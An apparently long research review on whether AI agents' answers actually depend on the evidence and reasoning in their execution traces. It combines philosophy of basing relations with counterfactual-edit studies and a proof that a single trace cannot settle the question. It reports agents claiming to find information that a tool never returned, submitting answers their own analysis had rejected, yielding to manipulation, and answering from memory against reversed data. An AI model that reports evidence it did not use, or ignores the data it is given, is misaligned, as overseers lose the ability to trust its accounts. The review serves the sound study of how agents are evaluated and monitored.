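Hint tests look for influences that the text leaves out, but they don't show whether the stated reasons affected the answer. To find out, researchers can change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested agents that had to decide which log files to move, using pairs of histories that were identical except that a particular file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. When the agents wrote their own reasoning, they never moved the file when it was locked, but they moved it when it was unlocked in 45 of 114 pairs with Qwen3-8B and 41 of 104 with Qwen3.5-9B.

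The researchers then gave the agents the history with the locked file, followed by the reasoning written for the unlocked version. The agents moved the locked file in 43 and 41 pairs, almost exactly as often as they had moved the unlocked one. In a further test, the file's lock changed once before the decision. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed the history, whether the agent moved the file changed in at most two pairs. So information about the lock affected the agents' actions almost entirely through the written reasoning.

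In this task, the answer depended heavily on the written reasoning. If the company's agent worked the same way, a sentence about the timing of the failures could help determine its answer. But an agent that follows its written reasoning so closely will also follow a mistake in it, even when the correct information is still in the history.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) tests individual steps by activation patching. Suppose someone asks a model where the author of a book was born, and the model first writes the author's name. The researchers would take the activations from a version in which this step names a different author and insert them where the model wrote the original name. They would then check whether the answer changed to the second author's birthplace. The test is demanding because merely confusing the model would be unlikely to produce that particular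 answer.

The researchers compared two models and found that the more capable one's stated steps affected its answers more often and more consistently. As tasks became harder, the weaker model's answers depended less on its stated steps. This complicates Boppana and colleagues' finding that written reasoning seemed to matter more on hard science questions than on recall questions. A model may have more need to reason in writing when a question is hard, but a weak model may be unable to use what it writes.

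### When evidence leaves no mark in the text

Ríos-García and colleagues ran their AI scientists more than 25,000 times across eight scientific areas, but their finding that agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces comes from a sample of 626 traces. The sampled agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B and wrote their reasoning between actions, in the style of ReAct.

Ríos-García and colleagues turned each trace into a graph. Its points were steps such as stating a hypothesis, running a test, receiving evidence and interpreting a result. Its arrows showed how the steps were connected, for example that a piece of evidence had informed a judgement or contradicted a hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under study, labelled the steps and drew the arrows. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns such as ignored evidence, which they defined as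 evidence with no arrow leading to a later judgement or hypothesis. The agents revised a hypothesis because evidence contradicted it in 26 per cent of traces, and used several independent tests to assess one hypothesis in 7 per cent.

The labelling rules probably overstated how often evidence was ignored. Every tool output counted as evidence, even a list of files. The labelling model could draw an arrow only where the text explicitly supported one, and had to leave it out if unsure. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7 per cent of the model's labels and arrows, but they seem mainly to have judged those the model had supplied, so their review is a weaker check on the arrows it left out.

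The measure also flags a whole trace if the agent ignored even one piece of evidence, so longer traces are more likely to be flagged. If an agent failed to mention a random 5 per cent of its results, a trace with 5 results would have a 23 per cent chance of containing an ignored one, and a trace with 20 would have a 64 per cent chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored some evidence in 81 per cent of its traces, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, even though it performed best and revised its hypotheses in response to contrary evidence more often (in 41 per cent of traces, against 13 per cent). Trace length may partly explain this, because Claude called the most tools.

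One of the study's examples shows how hard it is to identify ignored evidence. Claude was trying to work out the structure of a molecule, and a tool returned 20 candidates, including the right one. The graph has no arrow from this list to any later judgement, and the researchers describe the agent as guessing structures without consulting the list. But three messages later, Claude wrote that it was looking back at the list and would focus on the candidates with a certain chemical group, and it then tested a structure with that group. The list seems to have influenced what Claude did next, even though Claude used it badly.

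An agent can also use evidence without writing anything about it. Agent A's bare "yes" depended on the logs, but a graph of its trace would have no arrow from the logs to a judgement. Chacón Sartori makes a similar point about human experts, such as a craftsman who knows where to strike the chisel but can't explain how he knows.

Conversely, an agent can discuss evidence that has no effect on its answer. In another trace, Claude compared the spectrum of its unknown molecule with a simulation of its leading candidate. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed one from three. Claude concluded that the candidate was wrong but later submitted it anyway, saying that simulations are only approximate. A checker looking only for a correct interpretation of the result would have found one. Similarly, some agents in *Evaluation Theater* wrote down their suspicions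 and then gave in to manipulation.

In that example, the text at least reveals the conflict. The problem would be harder to notice if an agent described evidence that agreed with an answer it had already chosen. DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information it wanted even when the tool had returned only the word "content". So a correct sentence from agent B about the error log shows that B processed the log's contents, and may show that it recognised their importance, but B's answer could still come from its habit.

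### Do language models lack basing relations altogether?

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori argues for the much stronger conclusion that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing relations. He mainly means that models' actions are not based on the explanations they give. He tested this in two technical tasks by measuring how often a model's chosen action improved the outcome and how often its explanation matched the changes he observed.

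| Task | Action improved the outcome | Explanation matched the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Making compiled programs run faster | 72% | 41% |
| Choosing settings for training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

In the first task, the model often succeeded for reasons other than the ones it gave. For example, it recommended a change meant to make a program find data in the processor's fast memory more often. The program ran slightly faster, but it failed to find data there about as often as before. In the second task, the model often identified a problem correctly but chose an ineffective remedy. It recognised that a new training method had made training unstable, for instance, but its attempted fix left the network performing worse. Chacón Sartori concludes that sound explanations and successful actions didn't go together.

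The model may still have based its recommendation on the reasons it gave. Someone can act on a reason that is false. If the model recommended the change because of its mistaken theory about fast memory, its recommendation rested on that theory, just as the superstitious juror's belief rested on his horoscope. A sound explanation can also lead to a bad action. A doctor may diagnose a disease correctly and prescribe a drug for it that turns out not to work, but her prescription still rests on her diagnosis.

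To test whether the actions depended on the explanations, Chacón Sartori would have needed to change the explanations and see whether the actions changed. *Computation, Not Memory* reports a test of this kind on a different task, in which the actions followed the written reasoning. A language model's actions can therefore depend on its written reasoning, although the test involved only two small models.

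Chacón Sartori acknowledges that he studied only two tasks, which differed in more than how much the model could observe, and he estimates that his percentages could be off by 10 to 15 points. He claims only that the pattern can happen, without saying how common it is, and that claim is well supported. In both tasks, the model's explanations were coherent throughout, so their coherence did not indicate whether they were correct or whether the chosen action would work.

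## Can a single run show what the agent would have concluded from other evidence?

Suppose the first juror, who believes the defendant is innocent on the basis of the trial evidence, learns that all of it was forged. If his belief rested on that evidence, we would expect him to give it up, or at least become less sure. The superstitious juror might keep his belief after the same news, but he would probably change his mind if he learned he had read last week's horoscope. Counterfactual and dispositional accounts of basing start from reactions like these. They make basing depend on what a person would believe in other circumstances, but an execution trace records only what actually happened.

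### Losing a reason

On the dispositional account that Bondy describes, whether a belief rests on a reason depends on how the person is disposed to react to losing that reason. A disposition can exist without ever showing. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and the juror may be disposed to give up his belief even if nobody challenges the evidence.

The doctoral dissertation *Epistemic Reasons and the Basing Relation* (2001) examines a version of this account on which one belief can rest on another without any causal relation between them. This version covers background beliefs. For example, someone may believe that a shop is shut today because it is Sunday without thinking about either the shop or the day, and they would drop that belief if they stopped believing it was Sunday. The dissertation keeps a causal account for active thought. An agent that works through two logs before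 answering seems closer to active thought, so on this mixed view the causal account would probably apply to its answer.

Causal theorists need counterfactuals too. McCain, for instance, defines a cause by what would happen under an intervention, and Bondy argues that any plausible account of basing has to use counterfactual concepts. A causal theorist who wants to agree with Lehrer that the superstitious lawyer's belief rests on his complicated reasoning can say that a belief also rests on reasons that would have caused it if its actual cause had been absent. This idea comes from Swain, and most philosophers reject it. The case of the two jurors is a simpler argument for Bondy's view. They heard the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, and a natural way to say how they differ is to say what each would have believed without that evidence.

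Counterfactuals may be necessary for basing but not sufficient. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, describe Jane, who brews coffee every morning because it helps her wake up. She probably wouldn't brew it without that reason. She also might not brew it if it weren't mildly addictive, but its addictiveness isn't normally her reason. A test based only on what she would have done otherwise can't distinguish the fact that is her reason from the one that isn't. Vahid, in *Dispositions and the problem of the basing relation*, argues against using dispositions to exclude deviant causal chains.

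### What the three agents would have answered

For an agent, losing a reason can simply mean a change to the files it reads. Zhang and Li classify such changes by their effect on $s^*(E)$, the answer that the data $E$ support:

- A null edit $T_0$ leaves the supported answer as it was, so $s^*(T_0E) = s^*(E)$.
- A withdrawal $T_B$ removes so much evidence that the data no longer support any answer, so $s^*(T_BE)$ is undefined.
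- A reversal $T_C$ makes the data support a different answer $c'$, so $s^*(T_CE) = c' \neq s^*(E)$.

In the outage example, a null edit might renumber the log entries. A withdrawal could empty both logs, and a reversal could move the first failures to Thursday, before the update. The three agents would then answer the question of whether the update caused the outage as follows:

| Agent | Logs intact | Logs withdrawn | Logs reversed |
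|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Reports that it can't tell | No |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |

The company's trace comes from a run with the logs intact, in which all three agents give the same answer. Only withdrawing the logs would distinguish A from C, and only reversing them would distinguish B from C. The simple dispositional account covers only what happens when a reason is lost, so it implies that C's answer doesn't rest on the logs, even though C would have changed its answer if the logs had contradicted it.

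Withdrawing evidence can also make a deviant cause look like a good one. Removing the long log that pushed out one of agent E's instructions would change E's answer, just as it would change A's. But if the company gave E an equally long log showing the first failures on Thursday, E would still blame the update.

### Why no score from one run can tell them apart

Zhang and Li prove that this problem applies to any evaluator $M(\tau, a, c^*)$ that takes a trace $\tau$, the answer $a$ and the benchmark's correct answer $c^*$, and returns a score. The evaluator could be a structural check, a model judge or a person. For any trace and answer produced on data $E$, there are two possible agents that produce exactly that trace and answer on $E$ but respond differently to some change in $E$. So no evaluator of this form can determine whether the answer is evidence-grounded.

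They give only a sketch of the proof. For the outage, the full argument runs like this:

1. Take the recorded trace $\tau = (u_1, o_1, u_2, o_2)$ and the answer $a$ = "yes". The agent opened the change log and saw $o_1$, then opened the error log and saw $o_2$.
2. Define an agent $\pi$ that opens the same two logs in the same order. It answers yes if they show that the failures began just after the update, answers no if they show that the failures began earlier, and otherwise reports that it can't tell.
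3. Define another agent $\tilde{\pi}$ that opens the same two logs in the same order and answers yes whatever they contain.
4. Run both agents on the intact logs. Since $o_i = \mathrm{Exec}(u_i, E)$, the same actions on the same data return the same contents. Both agents produce $\tau$ and answer yes.
5. Run both agents on the reversed logs. Now $\pi$ answers no and $\tilde{\pi}$ answers yes, so only $\pi$ follows the evidence.
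6. An evaluator that receives only the original run gets the same $\tau$, $a$ and $c^*$ for both agents, so it must give them the same score. If the score is supposed to show whether the answer follows the evidence, it is wrong about one of them.

The same construction works for longer traces. Both agents can repeat the recorded actions and write the recorded reasoning word for word as long as the files return the recorded contents. They need to differ only when a file returns something else. Making the agent write more reasoning or fill in more fields therefore doesn't avoid the result, because $\tilde{\pi}$ could write the same text.

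The claim about "any" trace is slightly too strong, however. Step 5 would fail for agent D, which opened neither log, because reversing the logs would change nothing it received. The proof works only if the trace contains at least one observation that the change would affect, so the proposition applies to agents that read the evidence. These are the agents whose traces pass the company's checks.

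### Properties of runs and properties of systems

Computer scientists had already found a similar limit while studying how to keep secrets. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of permitted traces, which a system satisfies if every trace it can produce is in the set. One example is the rule that a program may not write to the network after it has read a file. An inspector can check this rule one run at a time, and can do the same for the company's rule that an agent must open the error log before it answers.

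Other requirements concern how runs relate to one another. A company may promise that its website's average response time, over all runs, is below one second. A slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast, so the slow run alone doesn't show whether the company kept its promise. An important example from security is noninterference, the requirement that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance can see. To check a run for noninterference, an inspector has to know what the low-clearance users would have seen without those commands, which depends on what happens in another run.

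Clarkson and Schneider call such requirements hyperproperties. If $S$ is the set of all traces that a system can produce, $P$ is a trace property and $H$ is a hyperproperty, then:

$$S \text{ satisfies } P \text{ if } S \subseteq P, \qquad S \text{ satisfies } H \text{ if } S \in H$$

A trace property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of systems. One example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Another system always outputs the secret. A run in which the secret and the output are both 1 could have come from either system, but only the second system lets an observer learn the secret from the output.

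The company has the same problem with the opposite aim. It can treat the logs as the secret and the answer as the public output, but it wants the logs to affect the answer. A condition close to one of Clarkson and Schneider's describes an agent whose answer ignores the logs:

$$\forall t, t' \in S:\; \mathrm{task}(t) = \mathrm{task}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{ans}(t) = \mathrm{ans}(t')$$

This means that any two runs on the same task end in the same answer, even if the logs differ. Agent B meets this condition, but agents A and C do not.

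Two runs can be enough to show that the logs affect an agent's answer, if the agent always behaves the same way when it receives the same text. If it answers yes with the intact logs and no with the reversed ones, the logs must have made the difference, though perhaps not in the way evidence should. Two matching answers wouldn't show that the logs have no effect, because a third version might have produced a different answer. Many agents also vary between identical runs, so the company would have to run each version several times and compare how often each answer came up.

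The rules that Elkoussy and Perez write for agents can't express this kind of dependence. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) explains that ordinary temporal logics refer to one path at a time, so they can't state requirements that relate several paths. One of its examples, which resembles what the company wants, is that a code that preserves information must never give two different inputs the same encoding. An inspector has to compare two runs to find a violation.

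### The debasing demon

In philosophy, a similar problem arises about a person's own beliefs. Descartes imagined a demon that makes our beliefs false. The philosopher Schaffer imagines a "debasing demon", which can leave our beliefs true and our reasons good but changes which beliefs rest on which reasons. For example, it makes someone believe that they have hands on the basis of a blind guess, then makes it seem to them that they believed it because they saw their hands. Bondy and Carter, in *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon*, set out the three assumptions behind this scenario:

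- Knowledge requires a belief that the person has formed properly on the basis of evidence.
- A person can form any belief on an improper basis.
- Whenever this happens, it can seem to the person later that they formed the belief properly.

Descartes' demon can't deceive me about whether I exist, because I have to exist for it to deceive me. But my belief that I exist could still have a bad basis, so the debasing demon seems to threaten even this knowledge.

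Bondy and Carter reply that the demon case is impossible on any plausible account of basing. They say it requires a person who holds a belief only for a bad reason but thinks they hold it for a good one. If thinking that a reason is good is enough for basing, the belief rests on the good reason. If it is necessary but not enough, the belief doesn't rest on the bad reason, because the person doesn't think that reason is good. On Turri's account, the bad reason would have to cause the belief through the person's own cognitive habits, but here the demon creates the connection. If a belief can also rest on reasons that would have caused it, this one rests on the good reason, which would have caused it if the bad one had been absent.

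Cunningham answers in *The Basis of Debasing Scepticism* that the demon doesn't need to supply a bad reason. It could sustain the belief through prejudice or wishful thinking, so that the belief rested on no reason at all. If Turri is right, a demon that bypasses the person's habits would produce this kind of belief.

Bondy and Carter also argue, following Leite, that sincerely declaring a reason can help determine what a belief rests on. Cunningham tests this with an example from Peacocke. A woman judges, on excellent evidence, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she doesn't believe it. Cunningham suggests that she only seems to draw an inference, because her reasoning has no effect on what she believes. An agent's written explanation could likewise have no effect on what it concludes.

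Cunningham's answer seems right, and it fits agent B. A habit of blaming the latest update isn't a reason, so B's answer may not rest on any reason. But the company's problem would remain even if Bondy and Carter were right about the demon. Zhang and Li's proposition concerns only how agents respond to changed data. A programmer could write both $\pi$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ in a few lines for logs with a fixed format.

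Conee's *Debasing Skepticism Refuted* accepts that an undetectable debasing demon is possible but denies that this stops us from knowing things. The company could similarly argue that, although some possible agent would produce agent A's trace while ignoring the logs, it doesn't follow that A is likely to be that agent.

### From possible agents to a particular one

The proposition covers every possible agent, including one scripted to reproduce a single trace, but the company is dealing with one particular agent and may know a lot about it.

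A company with access to the agent can do more than use evaluators of the form $M(\tau, a, c^*)$. If the agent is a simple program, the company can read its code. If it is a language model, the company can change the logs and run the agent again, much like the observer in Clarkson and Schneider's paper, who may reset a system at any time to start a new run. Repeating the run with the same logs would show how stable the answer is, but not whether it depends on the logs.

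Records of earlier runs can also help. If the agent has investigated 30 past outages and blamed the latest update every time, including 12 in which the logs clearly showed another cause, it is probably like agent B. If it identified the right cause each time, it is more likely to be like A or C. Earlier runs are weaker evidence than deliberately changing the logs, because past outages differ in many ways at once, and the agent may have got some of its correct answers from the wording of the question.

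Such background knowledge can make the content of a single trace informative. Suppose the company has tested its agent by changing the logs from past outages, so it knows in which of the original runs the answer depended on them. Let $D$ mean that the answer depends on the logs, and let $F$ mean that the agent checked whether both logs use the same time zone before it compared their times. The following numbers are invented. The answer depended on the logs in half of the runs. The agent made the time-zone check in 60 per cent of the runs where the answer depended on the logs, and in 15 per cent of the others. If a new trace contains the check, Bayes' rule gives:

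$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.60}{0.5 \times 0.60 + 0.5 \times 0.15} = 0.80$$

If the new trace doesn't contain the check, the probability falls:

$$P(D \mid \neg F) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.85} = 0.32$$

The check is informative because it mainly helps an agent that is going to use the times. Opening both logs leaves the probability at 50 per cent if the agent does so in every run, just as a pass from a gate that passes everything would.

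A second sign could raise the probability further. If it were three times as common in runs where the answer depended on the logs as in runs where it didn't, the odds would rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of about 92 per cent. This assumes the two signs occur independently within each group of runs. If some runs are more thorough than others, the signs may tend to occur together, and the second would then add less.

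This is consistent with the proposition, which implies that an agent could produce the trace without depending on the logs but doesn't establish how likely that is. The probability that the answer depended on the logs could reach 100 per cent only if the sign never occurred in a run where the answer didn't depend on them.

The company could calculate this only because it had already changed the evidence in other runs. Otherwise, it would have had to guess the 60 and 15 per cent. The figures could also go out of date. If the agent's developers started rewarding time-zone checks in training, the agent might make them in 55 per cent of the runs where its answer ignored the logs, instead of 15. A trace that contained the check would then raise the probability only from 50 to about 52 per cent.

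The company also has to make sure that its figures come from similar runs. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84 per cent of the runs where they followed the new evidence and 13 per cent of those where they kept their original answer. A report of full support would be a weaker sign of dependence in the company's runs than these figures suggest. The agents that kept their original answers were looking at data that contradicted them, whereas agent B could truthfully report that the company's intact logs fully supported its answer.

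## What happens when the evidence is changed and the agent is run again?

The company can find out what its agent would have concluded from different logs by editing the logs and running the agent again. It moves the first failures to Thursday and keeps the question, the instructions and the tools the same.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) applies the same method to plain text in a small case. An agent had to say where the founder of Cedar Museum was born. One passage named the founder, Mara Lin, and another gave her birthplace, so the agent answered Bellhaven. When the researchers removed the second passage, the agent replied that the evidence identified the founder but didn't give her birthplace. In other tests they only reworded the passages, and the agent kept its answer about 92 per cent of the time. Both kinds of test are necessary, because an agent that changed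 its answer after every edit would pass the removal tests but fail the rewording tests.

### Runs in which nothing relevant changed

An agent can also change its answer when nobody has edited anything, because most models choose each word partly at random. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this across 60,000 runs of six agent systems. The score from a single pass through a benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word.

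This variation can look like an effect of the change being tested. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a group of agents that rank the rare diseases a patient might have. Its developers removed, one at a time, agents that start work only after the ranking is finished, so their removal couldn't affect the ranking. The share of 624 patients whose correct disease was ranked first still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, because every rerun produced a new ranking. Someone who didn't know the order of the steps might have concluded that one of the removed agents was making the rankings worse.

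Suppose agent B answers yes in 80 per cent of its runs, whatever the logs contain. If the company runs it once with the intact logs and once with the reversed ones, there is a 16 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.2) that it will answer yes and then no, as if it had followed the evidence. With several runs of each version, the company can instead compare how often the answer differs from the original one:

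$$\Delta = \delta_{\text{edited}} - \delta_{\text{control}}$$

Here $\delta_{\text{edited}}$ is the share of runs on edited evidence that give a different answer, and $\delta_{\text{control}}$ is the same share for runs in which nothing relevant changed. For agent B, both would be about 20 per cent and $\Delta$ would be about zero.

The control runs should be stopped and restarted in the same way as the edited runs, so that any effect of restarting appears in both groups. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores a failed run to a chosen step, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. Its control, which it calls a placebo, restores the run to the same step but repeats the agent's original action.

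### An experiment on biological data

Zhang and Li took most of their questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on published studies that measured gene activity in individual cells. Only 22 of its 193 multiple-choice questions could be settled by calculating a single statistic from the supplied data. For 4 of those 22, the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, which left 18 questions.

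For each question they chose the statistic in advance. In the question about endothelial cells, the options were the genes PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic was each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and PECAM1 had the highest value. They then made three new versions of the data:

- For the null edit, they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors. PECAM1 still had the highest value.
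- For the withdrawal, they deleted PECAM1, so nobody could calculate its value.
- For the reversal, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, which gave PAX7 the highest value.

Other questions needed different edits. When a question asked which type of cell was most common, for example, the withdrawal edit made the types equally common, and the reversal edit removed some cells of the most common type. Zhang and Li recalculated the statistic on every edited file, and again on the raw counts inside it, before they accepted an edit.

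The tests covered three Claude models, two GPT-5.6 models and Biomni, a biomedical agent that ran on one of those Claude models. Each run began in a fresh workspace with the same instructions and no web access. Every agent except Biomni ran three times on each version.

Two runs of the Claude agents on the original data gave the same answer 98 per cent of the time. The rate was the same when one of the two runs followed a null edit. Chance therefore explains little of what happened after the other edits.

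The Claude agents scored 95 per cent with the original data and 83 per cent with no data, using only the question and a short description of the study. After a withdrawal, they still earned 77 per cent of the available credit. Only 35 per cent of these runs included a statement that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84 per cent of those the agents gave the benchmark's answer anyway. After a reversal, they followed the new evidence in 61 per cent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 per cent.

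Part of the result for withdrawals came from the answer format, which made the agents choose one of the listed options. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the Claude agents chose it in 57 per cent of withdrawal runs and never on intact data. With this option, credit after a withdrawal fell from 77 to 31 per cent. The option helped much less after a reversal, when the data did support an answer.

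### Four routes to a correct answer

To combine these tests, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA:

$$\mathrm{EGA} = \Pr\big[\,a(E) = c^* \;\land\; \big(a(T_BE) \neq a(E) \,\lor\, \mathrm{flag}(T_BE)\big) \;\land\; a(T_CE) = c'\,\big]$$

The agent must give the benchmark's answer $c^*$ on the original data $E$. After the withdrawal $T_B$, it must either change its answer or flag, meaning state that the data don't support one. After the reversal $T_C$, it must give the newly supported answer $c'$. The Claude agents met all three conditions only 41 per cent of the time. Under a stricter version, which requires a flag after a withdrawal, every agent scored between 17 and 28 per cent.

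The two edits also sort the correct answers into four routes:

| Route | After a withdrawal | After a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from the data | Changes or flags the answer | Follows the new evidence |
| Elimination | Keeps the answer without a flag | Follows the new evidence |
| Reacts to withdrawal only | Changes or flags the answer | Keeps the original answer |
| Recall | Keeps the answer without a flag | Keeps the original answer |

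Fewer than half of the correct runs showed the first pattern. About a fifth showed the elimination pattern, and a similar share showed the recall pattern. Some runs fit none of these patterns because the agent moved to a third option or gave no answer after the reversal.

In the outage example, agent A would take the first route and agent B the last. Agent C's answers would match the elimination row, although it knew about earlier outages and had eliminated nothing. Each route's name is a guess about what produced that pattern of answers.

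On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs on the original data answered PECAM1, and all 16 gave the same answer after Zhang and Li deleted that gene. Only the three runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 noted that the gene was missing. After the swap, the three Claude runs and two of the GPT-5.6-Terra runs chose PAX7, while the other eleven kept PECAM1. EGA was therefore 3 in 16, although every original answer was correct.

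Claude Opus 5.5 was the agent that noticed the missing gene and called PECAM1 "the only option left". Its runs count as recall, even though that explanation sounds like elimination, because it also kept PECAM1 when the gene was present but its values no longer fitted endothelial cells.

The wording of this question may have encouraged agents to rely on memory. The question was which marker "was used to identify" endothelial cells in human hamstring tendon. Read literally, this is about what some researchers did, and editing their data file doesn't change the answer. An agent may also have good reason to distrust surprising data. In another reversal, Claude Sonnet 5 found that RHO, a gene characteristic of the eye's rod cells, was far more active in cone cells. It concluded that the column was mislabeled and said that it was answering from known biology, as a careful biologist might have done.

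However, these explanations don't account for most of the failures. Most runs that kept the original answer after a reversal never mentioned a conflict. In addition, some reversals looked biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of different cells, and the Claude agents followed only 67 per cent of those.

### More accurate agents, less responsive answers

The agents with the highest accuracy were not the ones that responded best to the evidence:

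| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Haiku was the least accurate and had the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer when evidence was withdrawn, without flagging that it was missing. With six agents and 18 questions, the reversed ranking could be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence is 39 to 80 per cent.

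To test whether the agents failed to follow the new evidence because they couldn't analyse it, Zhang and Li took ten of the questions and replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the text. Accuracy without data fell from 87 to 27 per cent for the Claude agents, close to guessing among four options. Accuracy with data fell only from 94 to 91 per cent. The agents now followed reversed evidence in 93 per cent of runs, up from 58 per cent, and EGA rose from 39 to 69 per cent.

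So the agents could read the reversed data, but something about the names had stopped them from acting on it. The most likely explanation is what they already knew about the genes, although names also carry other hints about how to analyse the data. The codes helped less when evidence was withdrawn. Agents checked the three genes that were still present, found that none fitted, and chose the missing one.

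### Synthetic problems

The other four problems came from GeneBench-Pro, which uses computer-generated genetic data with a known correct answer. In each problem, part of the data can be reversed with an exactly predictable effect on the correct answer. In one, the agent has to calculate how much stronger a DNA loop is in a group of cases than in a control group, so swapping the two groups should change the sign of the answer. The other three reversals were relabelling the ancestors of a breeding population, recoding the two variants of a gene, and swapping two sites in the DNA.

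On the first problem, Opus estimated the difference at 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it. The correct values were 2.40 and −2.40. Opus had followed the change in the data exactly, but both estimates were too far off to pass, so the benchmark gave it zero both times, the same as an agent that ignored the swap.

Over all four problems, the Claude agents' answers changed as they should in 53 per cent of cases. Repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47 per cent of the time, so the agents followed the reversals about as well as the variation between their runs allowed. Opus passed 42 per cent of the original problems and Haiku passed none. The agents had little prior knowledge to rely on in these problems, and their main weakness was the analysis.

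The results were harder to interpret when evidence was withdrawn. In two of the problems, Zhang and Li shuffled the data so that genes and traits were no longer associated. The agents never reported that the evidence was gone. They fitted a model as usual and reported finding no effect, which at least reflects the shuffled data.

### Could a judge have told from the trace?

Zhang and Li also gave a model judge condensed traces from the reversed versions, along with the benchmark's original answer. Under ordinary instructions, the judge's AUROC for picking out the runs that followed the new evidence was 0.12, far worse than guessing, because it gave higher scores to runs that agreed with the original answer. The AUROC rose to 0.83 when they told the judge that matching this answer wasn't enough and that an answer unsupported by the agent's own analysis must score low.

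A trace can be quite informative when the data contradict the answer, because a reader can see the mismatch. With the original data there is no mismatch, so Zhang and Li's proof still applies.

### Destroying what an agent saw

The method used on the company's text logs also works on video. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers questions about long videos. The agent picks out some frames, a model describes them in words, and the agent answers from the descriptions. The researchers scrambled each chosen frame, which kept its overall mix of coarse and fine detail but destroyed the picture. They then had the model describe the frames and the agent answer again. For the control, which they call a sham, they repeated the description and answer steps with the frames intact.

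Across 1,258 questions, the agent changed its answer in 63.9 per cent of replays with destroyed frames and 34.6 per cent of sham replays. The difference, 29.3 percentage points, is a better estimate of how often destroying the frames changed the answer than the 63.9 per cent alone, which would suggest that nearly two thirds of the answers depended on the frames. The difference was almost the same in three separate repetitions of the experiment.

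The results for individual questions were much less reliable. With $k$ replays of each kind, the variance of the estimated difference for one question is:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta}) = \frac{\delta_d(1 - \delta_d) + \delta_s(1 - \delta_s)}{k}$$

Here $\delta_d$ and $\delta_s$ are the probabilities that the answer changes after destruction and after the sham. AlHamidi and colleagues used three replays of each kind. For a question with the average probabilities, 0.639 and 0.346, the standard deviation would be about 0.39, which is larger than the difference of 0.29 they were trying to measure. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 46 replays of each kind. In the first repetition, 372 questions had a difference of exactly zero after three replays. After ten replays, the difference was above zero for 180 of these questions and below zero for 70.

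A company that wants to know whether its agents generally use the logs can learn a lot by rerunning many cases a few times each. To learn whether an agent used the logs in one particular case, it would need far more reruns of that case, unless the agent is as stable as those Zhang and Li tested.

AlHamidi and colleagues also report that a question's score was barely better than chance at predicting whether the agent had found the part of the video that human annotators marked as containing the answer. This does not count heavily against the score, because an agent can rely heavily on the wrong frames, and useful evidence may lie outside the marked part. More than half of the agent's correct answers came from runs that retrieved nothing from the marked part.

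### Masking and deleting what an agent read

*DataTrace*, the benchmark in which agents look for the cause of a database fault, counts a correct diagnosis as grounded if the agent inspected at least half of the relevant evidence. In a small test of whether agents used what they inspected, *DataTrace* reran 55 tasks with one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Whenever a tool was about to show the agent a relevant item for the first time, it returned a notice of restricted access instead.

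With the evidence masked, the agent changed 2 of the 17 diagnoses that had counted as grounded (12 per cent) and none of the 3 that had been correct with too little evidence. The benchmark's developers rightly draw no firm conclusion from this. Even if each diagnosis in the second group also had a 12 per cent chance of changing, the chance that all three would stay the same is 69 per cent. The developers also ran no repeats with the evidence left visible. If this agent varied as much as the video agent did under the sham, it would have changed about 6 of the 17 diagnoses with nothing masked.

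The low rate also doesn't show that the agent ignored the evidence. The agent could have learned the same facts from items that the test left visible, and if either source was enough on its own, removing one may change nothing.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted documents on a much larger scale. Their agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and answered questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. The first useful passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent searched for her name and found the party in another passage. A reader given only the first passage couldn't have answered the question, but the agent needed that passage to find the second.

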